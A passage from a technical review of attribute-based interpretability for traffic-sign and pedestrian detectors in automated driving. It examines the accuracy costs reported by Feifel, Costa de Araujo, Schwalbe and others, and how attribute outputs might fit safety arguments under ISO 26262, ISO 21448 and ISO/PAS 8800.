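*Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019), by Max Losch, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele, reported a more favourable result from an early experiment on street scenes. They inserted a layer of attributes, such as object parts and materials, into a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class. They reported that the network recovered its original accuracy even though the layer replaced thousands of feature channels with tens of attribute channels. The layer kept separate values for each position in the image, so it could pass on much more information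 than a single list of attributes for the whole scene.

### Prototypes: the baseline decides the verdict

In 2021, Feifel and colleagues compared the prototype detector with two versions of CSP, the conventional detector they built it from. The prototype detector had a log-average miss rate of 13.78%, which was 7.5% lower in relative terms than the 14.90% of their own simplified version of CSP. (The paper's text gives 15.52% for the simplified version, but its table gives 14.90%.) The published full version of CSP had a miss rate of 11.00%, so the prototype detector's was 25% higher.

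The simplified version shares its code and settings with the prototype detector, so it is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the prototypes themselves. A carmaker choosing a detector would compare the prototype detector with the best available alternative, so the full version is the better baseline for that choice.

A fair test of the prototypes also needs a strong baseline. The simplified CSP left out both an output that corrects each box's position and a training technique that averages the network's weights over time. The position output can't account for much of the gap, because the published CSP without it still reached 11.40%. The other 3.5 points must come from the weight averaging or other differences in training. If the prototypes only made up for part of what was missing, their advantage would disappear in a well-trained detector.

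Later work by the same group shows how weak the simplified baseline was. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, first presented in 2022, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 conventional detectors, 11 with each of four backbones. The detectors with CSP's backbone averaged 11.0%, and those with HRNet, the best backbone, averaged 9.1%.

### What Feifel's miss rate measures

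In his dissertation, Feifel replaced the usual benchmark with a measure he considers closer to what a vehicle needs. It counts only clearly visible pedestrians and separates those within 24 metres, roughly the braking distance from 30 km/h, from those between 24 and 48 metres away. He calculates the miss rate at nine confidence thresholds, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, and takes the geometric mean:

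average miss rate = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

The ghost-based version sets the thresholds using only the number of ghost detections. Badly placed boxes around real people then don't count toward the false-positive limit, so the detector can use a lower threshold and find more pedestrians.

A geometric mean gives extra weight to the thresholds where the detector does best. Miss rates of 1% and 4%, for example, average 2% instead of 2.5%. This is a problem when a detector misses almost nobody. The Cityscapes test photographs contain 416 clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, so missing one person gives a miss rate of 0.24%. Feifel reports 0.16% for the prototype detector, which is possible only if it missed nobody at some thresholds. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation has to replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of that number affects the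 result.

The version that counts all false positives is less affected by this problem. By that measure, the prototype detector missed 0.92% of nearby pedestrians, compared with 2.18% for the conventional detector. Among pedestrians farther away, the prototype detector missed more, 6.89% compared with 5.07%. Prototypes seem to have reduced misses at short range and increased them at longer range, at least in this pair of detectors.

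### Body parts: a difference of four pedestrians

Feifel tested the detector with concept vectors on synthetic images, with two backbones:

| Measure | Distance | MDLA, baseline | MDLA, concept vectors | HRNet, baseline | HRNet, concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-based miss rate | up to 24 m | 2.71% | 2.44% | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| Ghost-based miss rate | 24 to 48 m | 1.95% | 1.69% | 1.79% | 1.92% |
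| Miss rate with all false positives | up to 24 m | 3.76% | 3.45% | 4.69% | 4.68% |
| Miss rate with all false positives | 24 to 48 m | 3.29% | 3.18% | 3.22% | 3.24% |

According to the dissertation's text, the concept-based detector did better on all the proposed measures. That is true with MDLA, but with HRNet it was worse on three of the four measures and only 0.01 points better on the fourth.

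Feifel also compared the detectors at fixed error rates. With 0.1 ghost detections allowed per image, the concept-based detector missed 2.06% of nearby pedestrians and the baseline missed 2.26%. With one false positive of any kind allowed per image, the concept-based detector missed 1.92% and the baseline 1.73%. The test images contain 2,083 nearby pedestrians, so the concept-based detector missed about four fewer people than the baseline in the first comparison (43 against 47) and about four more in the second (40 against 36).

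Differences of this size can easily arise from the random starting values. The dissertation's tables give one value per detector, but the study of 44 detectors gives an idea of the spread. For MDLA, the 95% confidence interval for the average ghost-based miss rate of nearby pedestrians was 2.5% to 3.1% over 11 runs. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points between runs, which is larger than the 0.27-point improvement from the concept vectors. Those detectors worked on real photographs with a slightly different definition of "nearby", so the spread on synthetic images may be smaller.

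Results also vary with which version is kept from a training run. Feifel retrained the conventional MDLA detector on Cityscapes and kept the version that did best on his own measure instead of the usual benchmark. The detector's ghost-based miss rate for nearby pedestrians fell from 2.61% to 1.16%, with no change to its design.

The evidence for concept vectors is stronger when a detector trained on synthetic images is tested on real photographs. In this test, the ghost-based miss rate for nearby pedestrians was 9.98% with concept vectors and 11.74% without, and the other three measures also improved. Both rates are far too high for a vehicle, but the improvement is consistent with the better recognition of body parts that Feifel found in the same test.

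None of these results shows how much accuracy a detector would lose if it had to decide from named body parts, because the concept vectors do not directly influence the boxes. A real bottleneck would probably reduce accuracy more.

### When extra labels help detection

An attribute head can affect accuracy only through the shared features, and researchers have long hoped it would help. In *Pedestrian Detection Aided by Deep Learning Semantic Tasks* (2015), Yonglong Tian and colleagues trained a detector to predict attributes such as "carrying a backpack" along with features of the scene, so that it would stop confusing pedestrians with tree trunks and poles. They reported lower miss rates than those of earlier deep networks. The reasons in Xu and colleagues' driving network also improved its predicted actions.

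Feifel's results on Cityscapes are less encouraging. He added the body-part head to the conventional detector and tested it with four backbones. The table shows miss rates for nearby pedestrians:

| Backbone | Ghost-based, without body parts | Ghost-based, with body parts | All false positives, without body parts | All false positives, with body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 0.82% | 2.64% | 3.93% | 8.87% |
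| CSP-ResNet-50 | 1.47% | 0.31% | 3.74% | 5.02% |
| MDLA | 1.16% | 0.24% | 2.18% | 3.03% |
| HRNet | 0.08% | 0.07% | 1.00% | 2.65% |

The ghost-based rate improved with three backbones, though the change for HRNet is far smaller than one pedestrian. The rate that counts all false positives got worse with all four backbones, and also for pedestrians farther away. Feifel explains that the body-part head reduced ghost detections but led to more boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. He still describes the detector with body parts as better on both measures for nearby pedestrians.

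A possible reason is that the two tasks require different information from the same features. Labelling a leg requires identifying what kind of surface a cell shows, whereas drawing a box requires the person's exact centre and height. Engineers could give detection more weight in the loss, as Mordan and colleagues did, but that might make the attributes less accurate.

Feifel tested the effect of adding body parts on a dataset of photographs and the effect of adding concept vectors on a dataset of synthetic images. Their combined effect on either dataset is therefore unknown, and adding the two differences would not estimate it reliably.

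### Attempts to close the gap

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that bottlenecks are often less accurate than a classifier trained directly on the same image features, and that this discourages people from using them. Their experiments use everyday photographs and no driving data.

They also found that some bottlenecks have a small gap for the wrong reason. Many recent designs compute the attributes as weighted sums of the image features, and the class scores as weighted sums of the attributes. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose an image has only two features, u and v, and the attributes are a = u + v and b = u − v. An ordinary classifier with the score 3u + v loses nothing in the bottleneck, because

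2a + b = 2(u + v) + (u − v) = 3u + v

The names of the attributes make no difference to this result. Tapli and colleagues replaced the attributes with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law, and these bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. A bottleneck that is as accurate as an ordinary network may therefore not be restricted by its attributes at all.

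The driving network of Echterhoff and colleagues may have a similar weakness. It represents an image by its similarity to 643 descriptions, while the image features from the same type of pretrained model have only 512 values. The similarities could therefore contain nearly all the information in the features. If so, the large differences in accuracy between the two versions reflect how easily the second network learned from each format, more than any loss of accuracy from using attributes.

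To fix this, Tapli and colleagues first add a non-linear step to the attribute predictor, so that the two halves no longer collapse into one weighted sum. They then use distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs. The teacher is an ordinary classifier on the same image features. They train the bottleneck's last layer to match both the correct labels and the teacher's scores for all classes. For a roadwork sign, those scores might also show that the image looks a little like another warning sign, which the label alone does not.

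They report that this narrows the accuracy gap without adding unnamed units. The teacher affects only the last layer, so it doesn't distort the attribute values. But the teacher produced its answers without any attributes, so training the last layer to imitate them may make that layer rely on leakage.

### Labels and computing time

The amount of labelling work varies far more between tasks than the amount of computation. The German signs need 43 descriptions with 43 yes-or-no entries each, or 1,849 entries in total, regardless of the number of photographs. Labelling just the 12,630 test images one by one would take about 543,000 decisions.

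Pedestrians have no catalogue, so someone has to mark their body parts in each photograph. In Feifel's experiments, the conventional detector with a body-part head, trained on labelled photographs, had a ghost-based miss rate of 0.24% for nearby pedestrians. The concept-based detector, trained on labelled synthetic images and adapted with unlabelled photographs, had a rate of 3.09%, or roughly 13 missed people out of 416 instead of one. The detectors also differ in design, but most of the gap probably comes from the labels, since the concept vectors had helped in the transfer to real images.

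Pretrained models that match images to phrases avoid this labelling, but engineers then have to check their output.

The extra computation in the vehicle is small. The label predictor for the German signs has about 10,000 weights, whereas image backbones have millions. The prototype detector compares 256 numbers with four prototypes in each of 131,072 grid cells, which takes about 134 million multiplications per image. Its ResNet-50 backbone needs roughly 4 billion multiplications for a 224 × 224 pixel image, and about 40 times as many for a full-size Cityscapes photograph.

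Training the concept-based detector takes more computing resources because adapting it to real photographs requires three copies of the network. One copy generates labels automatically, a second learns from those labels, and a third, the only one used in the vehicle, keeps a running average of the second's weights.

Measuring the loss of accuracy properly takes the most computing time, because each design has to be trained many times. If runs vary by 0.45 points, a developer would need more than 40 runs of each design for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.27 points. Feifel and colleagues did 11 runs per backbone, each with up to 50,000 training steps on two GPUs.

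## How could attribute outputs support a safety argument?

A carmaker that wants to sell an automated driving function has to explain, with evidence, why the function is safe enough. This structured explanation is called a safety argument, safety case or assurance case. It always refers to a stated context, because a function that is acceptably safe on a dry highway may not be safe on a snowy city street. Attribute outputs could add requirements to such an argument, supply evidence about how the network works, or serve as a safeguard while the vehicle drives. The most detailed proposals concern traffic signs, and a few concern pedestrians.

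Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN). The table explains its elements, with an invented example for the system that Costa de Araujo and colleagues had in mind, which hands control to the driver before a construction zone:

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim the argument has to support | The network recognises roadwork signs reliably enough for the handover |
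| Context | The conditions in which the claim should hold | Highways in Germany |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | Roadwork signs match the official catalogue |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Consider each way in which recognition could fail |
| Evidence (GSN calls it a "solution") | A result that supports a goal | A test report with the recall for roadwork signs |

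A well-organized argument tree can still rest on weak evidence. The diagram looks the same whether the test report covers a year of driving or one sunny afternoon, so a reviewer has to check what each piece of evidence shows and what result would have counted against the goal.

### What the standards ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for a camera-based network:

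| Document | Edition | Source of danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Malfunctions, such as hardware faults and software bugs | A memory fault deletes a detection |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Limits of a function that works as built | The network misses a sign in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors and faults of AI components | Training left the network unable to recognise dirty signs |

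ISO 26262 requires a safety case for functional safety. Costa de Araujo and colleagues summarise ISO 21448 as requiring an argument that wrong outputs from the network will not lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the AI function meets its safety requirements with sufficient confidence.

Developers use these documents together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because that system has no complex sensors. A traffic-sign or pedestrian detector has a camera, so it needs all three.

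Two of the documents are changing. ISO has circulated a draft of ISO 26262's software part that will replace the 2018 edition, and it lists 14 October 2026 as the ballot-stage date for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a first edition that ISO already lists as due for revision.

Safety standards do not seem to require readable outputs. Feifel writes that existing standards do not require interpretability, although he still treats ISO/PAS 8800 as a draft. ISO's summary of the published version describes safety-related properties that developers can use in their argument. According to the summary, the document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A developer could choose interpretability as one of these properties, but the summary does not present it as a requirement.

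Legal transparency requirements are separate from the safety argument. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This requirement does not apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval, but future vehicle rules must take it into account. Even if it did apply directly, a network would not necessarily have to report attributes.

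### The semantic gap

Attributes are supposed to help with what safety researchers call the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. For an ordinary traffic-sign network, much of that specification consists of labelled photographs. The designers want the network to recognise an official sign that warns of roadworks ahead, but each label gives the right answer for only one photograph. It does not specify whether a sign lying on a trailer counts, or one that faces another carriageway. It also does not specify that the network should rely on the construction symbol rather than on the orange cones that often stand nearby.

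Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the difference between the specification and what the network has learned. An attribute list helps make the designers' intention explicit by adding that a roadwork sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. Empirical testing is still needed to establish whether the network has learned to detect these properties, because no specification can show this.

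The list also omits part of the intention, because it describes the sign's design but not the distance, angle, dirt or lighting conditions under which the network has to recognise it. Nor does it settle the case of the trailer. Costa de Araujo and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that attributes can "fully specify" images. The attributes also need their own definitions. Two annotators may disagree about whether a faded border is still red, though that is easier to settle than what counts as a roadwork sign in general.

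### From one requirement to six

Costa de Araujo and colleagues start with a single requirement, "Roadwork signs shall be detected", and refine it into six that engineers can measure:

| Requirement | Applies to | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| SR1.1 | Class "roadwork" | Recall |
| SR1.2 | Class "roadwork" | Precision |
| SR1.3 | White | Recall on roadwork signs |
| SR1.4 | Red border | Recall on roadwork signs |
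| SR1.5 | Triangular | Recall on roadwork signs |
| SR1.6 | Construction symbol | Recall on roadwork signs |

Each measure has to reach a threshold between 0 and 1. An ordinary network can be tested only against SR1.1 and SR1.2, because it does not output attributes.

Suppose engineers set every attribute threshold at 99% and test the network on 1,000 roadwork signs. The network may then miss each attribute on ten signs. If it misses all four on the same ten signs, it gets all four right on the other 990. But if the misses fall on different signs, they affect 40 signs and leave only 960. The thresholds therefore guarantee no more than this:

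share with all four right ≥ 1 − 4 · (1 − 0.99) = 0.96

If the errors were independent, the result would be almost the same, 0.99⁴ = 0.9606. To guarantee 99% for all four attributes together, engineers would need to require 99.75% for each.

A network that misses only the symbol can mistake a roadwork sign for a yield sign, so a network could pass all four attribute requirements and still have less than 99% recall for the class. The attribute requirements can therefore supplement SR1.1 but not replace it.

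Recall alone is also too easy to satisfy, because a network that reported every attribute for every image would have 100% recall on all four. Engineers therefore also need to limit false reports. Costa de Araujo and colleagues note that any class requirement can also apply to attributes, and that testers can check for attributes that should be absent, such as digits on a roadwork sign. Their full list has 39 attributes that a roadwork sign should not have. If the network wrongly reported each of these on 0.1% of roadwork signs, it could report at least one false attribute on up to 3.9% of the signs.

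The thresholds have to come from the vehicle's task. In a hypothetical example, the system may miss at most one construction zone in 1,000, and every zone has two consecutive roadwork signs. If misses were independent, the network could miss 3.2% of signs, because it would then miss both signs in about 0.1% of zones (0.032 × 0.032). Even then, 99% recall on each of four attributes would not be enough, because the errors could affect up to 4% of signs. If snow tends to cover both signs at once, the permitted miss rate per sign falls towards 0.1%, and each attribute would need a recall of up to 99.975%.

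This calculation is still needed under ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the AI requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, the definition of its inputs and weaknesses found in operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The paper says such targets are not available for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request.

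Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not choose thresholds, and they report recall for the class but not for the four attributes. Their six requirements illustrate how to write a specification, but the paper does not show that their network meets it.

### Where attributes fit in the argument

For the wider argument, Costa de Araujo and colleagues use a template that Burton and Herd published in 2023. Its top goal is that the machine-learning system satisfies its safety requirements in a defined context. The template assumes that other work has dealt with hardware faults, and it divides the top goal into five smaller ones. The middle column gives the contribution that Costa de Araujo and colleagues claim for a concept bottleneck:

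| Goal | Claimed contribution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Attributes describe each class | They do not describe viewing conditions |
| The data are sufficient | None listed | Attribute labels apply to whole classes |
| The design suits the task | Readable middle layer, with rules to limit known weaknesses | The attribute predictor is still unreadable |
| Tests demonstrate the required performance | Additional requirements for attributes | No thresholds or attribute results |
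| The system handles failures in operation | Rules that flag implausible attributes | They caught one of the four published mistakes |

The missing entry for data is a little surprising, because the group also suggest that attributes could help engineers check how well a dataset covers the signs. But when each label applies to a whole class, counting the triangular signs only means adding up the counts for the triangular classes. Labels for each photograph would be more useful, because they could show, for instance, that hardly any roadwork sign in the dataset has a partly covered symbol.

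The same rules support both the design goal and the operation goal. This is legitimate, but a reviewer should not count the two uses as independent safeguards, because both goals lose support if the rules miss most errors.

### Enforcing attributes and splitting the network

Schwalbe and Schels also begin with a GSN tree, but theirs deals more directly with what happens inside the network. To argue that systematic faults are unlikely, a developer has to show that the network performs safely on representative tests, withstands small changes to its input, and uses the right concepts in a sensible way. For speed-limit signs, using the right concepts would mean detecting the digits and telling them apart. Schwalbe and Schels found few methods for measuring whether a network uses such concepts, and they propose two ways to fill the gap.

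With concept enforcement, engineers choose attributes that matter for the task and make the network produce them as intermediate outputs. They then write rules about these attributes, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and use a program called a solver to search for inputs that break a rule. If it finds any, they retrain the network with these counterexamples or change the loss.

A solver can prove that a rule holds for every input in a defined range, but the "usually" in another suggested rule, "pedestrians usually don't fly", allows exceptions, such as a child jumping off a wall. Engineers would have to make such a rule strict by stating its exceptions, or treat a violation as a warning. Existing solvers also differ in the kinds of network and rule they can handle.

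To modularise a network, engineers remove weak connections and split it at its readable outputs. They can then test the part that finds digits separately from the part that chooses the speed limit. Schwalbe and Schels expect this to simplify the safety argument, because they believe the effort it requires grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The split between the attribute module and the classifier works only if the readable attribute values are the only information that passes between them. If small shifts in the "triangular" value also encode the class, as they can in a network with leakage, it is wrong to describe the connection as "shape". Replacing the attribute module with a more accurate one could then make the classifier worse.

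Hard attributes avoid hidden shifts of this kind and make the second module unusually easy to check. In Costa de Araujo and colleagues' network, that module, the label predictor, receives only 43 yes-or-no values. For each of the 43 official descriptions, engineers could test the correct list of values, the 43 lists with one error and the 903 lists with two. That makes at most 43 × 947 = 40,721 lists, few enough to test them all. Engineers would then know how the label predictor responds to any one or two wrong attributes, but not how often such errors occur, which depends on the attribute predictor.

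Schwalbe and Schels tested only the analysis that both proposals need. They trained a classifier to 98.2% accuracy on 15 classes of German traffic signs, then searched its internal features for the digits on speed-limit signs. For the digit 3, they compared the area where the features indicated the digit with the area it actually occupied. The best setup reached an average overlap of 0.47 over ten runs, and several others stayed below 0.1.

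This shows that the network's features contain some information about where a 3 is, but not that the network uses this information to choose the class, as the safety goal requires. Schwalbe and Schels mention a way to measure a concept's influence on the decision but report no such measurement. They also did not enforce a rule, run a solver or split a network. The body-part rule that Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid later tested does not show that a network uses such information to decide either, because they used the rule only to flag doubtful images.

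### Tracing requirements in a pedestrian detector

Feifel and colleagues based their approach on DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Under this standard, developers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones from which programmers can write code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This is difficult with a neural network because training determines most of its behaviour, and programmers don't write separate code for a requirement such as "recognise a leg".

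The group applied the method to their prototype detector, which compares feature vectors with four unnamed reference points. Their high-level requirement is that the latent space shall be interpretable. They derived six low-level requirements from it and traced each to learned parts of the network:

| Low-level requirement | Learned parts |
|---|---|
| The latent space has an explicit structure | Prototypes |
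| Feature vectors describe pedestrians' centres | Prototypes |
| Confidence comes from interpretable reasoning | Prototypes |
| Statistics from the training data set the threshold for a detection | Prototypes and normalisation layer |
| The detector combines the prototypes' results linearly | Prototypes and the weights for the four similarities |
| A pedestrian's size comes from the same feature vectors | Prototypes and height output |

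They also traced the requirements to source code, such as the loss and the distance calculation, so an engineer who changes the normalisation layer can look up which requirement to recheck.

The traced parts of the network contain only about 1,300 numbers, made up of four prototypes of 256 numbers each, the normalisation values and the weights of the two outputs. Feifel and colleagues leave out the ResNet-50 backbone, which has more than 20 million weights, because they consider its features unreadable. If the backbone gives a pedestrian in a dark coat the same features as a tree trunk, the detector can meet all six requirements and still miss the person.

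The six requirements describe how the detector should reach a decision, but none requires it to find pedestrians. A complete safety argument would therefore also need requirements for its miss rate. Feifel and colleagues say that they are not offering a complete argument.

Their evidence for the six requirements consists of plots. One shows the feature vectors from 16 photographs in two dimensions, and another compares similarities across the validation set. They write that a conclusive argument would need measurable results from tests based on the requirements, and leave the design of those tests to future work.

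In his dissertation, Feifel reduces the list to four low-level requirements and adds a GSN tree. In one branch, he uses miss rates to argue that the detector finds clearly visible pedestrians near the vehicle. In the other, he argues that a structured latent space and better transfer from synthetic to real images reduce the network's weaknesses. He supports the second branch partly with latent-space scores, which measure much the same distances as the training loss. He calls the tree an initial argument and leaves robustness, uncertainty and other detection errors open.

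### What a reviewer could object to

Costa de Araujo and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the attribute predictor is still a black box. They hope concept whitening could help, though whitened features can also leak information.

A safety argument does not require engineers to understand every weight in the attribute predictor. They can test the predictor from outside, as they would test any component, and the attributes let them test it on 43 narrower questions instead of only on the final class. This makes the predictor easier to test and helps engineers find faults, but it does not make the predictor easier to understand, and engineers should not claim otherwise in the safety argument.

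Requirements are harder to write for pedestrians than for signs because no catalogue defines a pedestrian. Costa de Araujo and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to using their method more widely. A requirement such as "legs shall be detected" makes no sense for someone whose legs are behind a car, and a list of typical body parts may describe a wheelchair user poorly. Engineers could limit the requirement to visible parts, for example by requiring 99% recall on all heads that are at least half visible. Testing against this requirement could reveal that a detector is poor at recognising heads under hoods. But it would not define a pedestrian, so engineers would still need a separate requirement to detect people regardless of which parts are visible.

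Readable outputs may also make reviewers more confident than they should be. A reviewer who sees "white, red border, triangular, construction symbol" next to a correct label will probably assume that the network detected each property, although it may have recognised the sign first and then looked up its properties. Costa de Araujo and colleagues treat agreement between attributes and labels as support for a traceable argument, but their design almost guarantees this agreement whenever the attributes are right.

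Developers can reduce this risk by stating the assumption as a separate goal in the tree, such as "the network predicts each attribute from the part of the sign that shows it". They could then cite tests with repainted borders and swapped symbols as evidence for that goal. If nobody has run such tests, they can mark the goal as undeveloped in GSN, which lets a reviewer find the gap but does not make up for the missing evidence.

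The hardest objection to answer is that measured performance may be enough for a safety argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that its statistical methods largely apply whatever the underlying technology, though machine learning needs extra care with problems such as overfitting. If a network misses few enough signs in a large and realistic enough test, it may not matter whether anyone can read its intermediate outputs. By this standard, the ordinary traffic-sign network has a better safety case than the less accurate bottleneck network.

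Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of data. If a network recognises 299 independent roadwork signs without a miss, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 signs without a miss. Consecutive video frames of the same sign are not independent, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

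Attributes only partly reduce this burden. Many signs have a red border, so testers can collect evidence about "red border" from common signs and use it for a rare one. But the attribute that matters most, the construction symbol that distinguishes roadwork signs from yield signs, appears only on roadwork signs, so testers need as many of those as before to test it.

Attributes could help reveal flaws that a test set misses. For example, if every roadwork sign in the test images has cones beside it, a network that relies on the cones will pass. Testers could also find this flaw without attributes, by removing the cones from the images and checking whether the predicted class changes. Attributes would also indicate which intermediate step failed, which helps engineers repair the network but does not by itself show that the repaired network is safe.

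ISO/PAS 8800 has a heading on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", which suggests that ISO expects developers to consider both. Attributes could support the qualitative argument by explaining why a measured result should also hold for signs outside the test set. This would require evidence that the network detects the attributes separately and that its decision depends on them.

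### No finished safety case so far

Costa de Araujo and colleagues, Schwalbe and Schels, and Feifel all present templates or partial arguments. None presents a completed safety case for a vehicle or an independent assessor's opinion on whether attributes are acceptable evidence.

The traffic-sign study came from a German research project whose final report, *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), lists two employees of the testing company SGS-TÜV among its authors. The report describes more than 80 methods and tools for developing and monitoring vehicle software, and states that four industrial demonstrations made safety-critical development more efficient and easier to trace. Its summary does not mention the concept bottleneck, and SGS-TÜV's participation in the project does not mean the company assessed the bottleneck.
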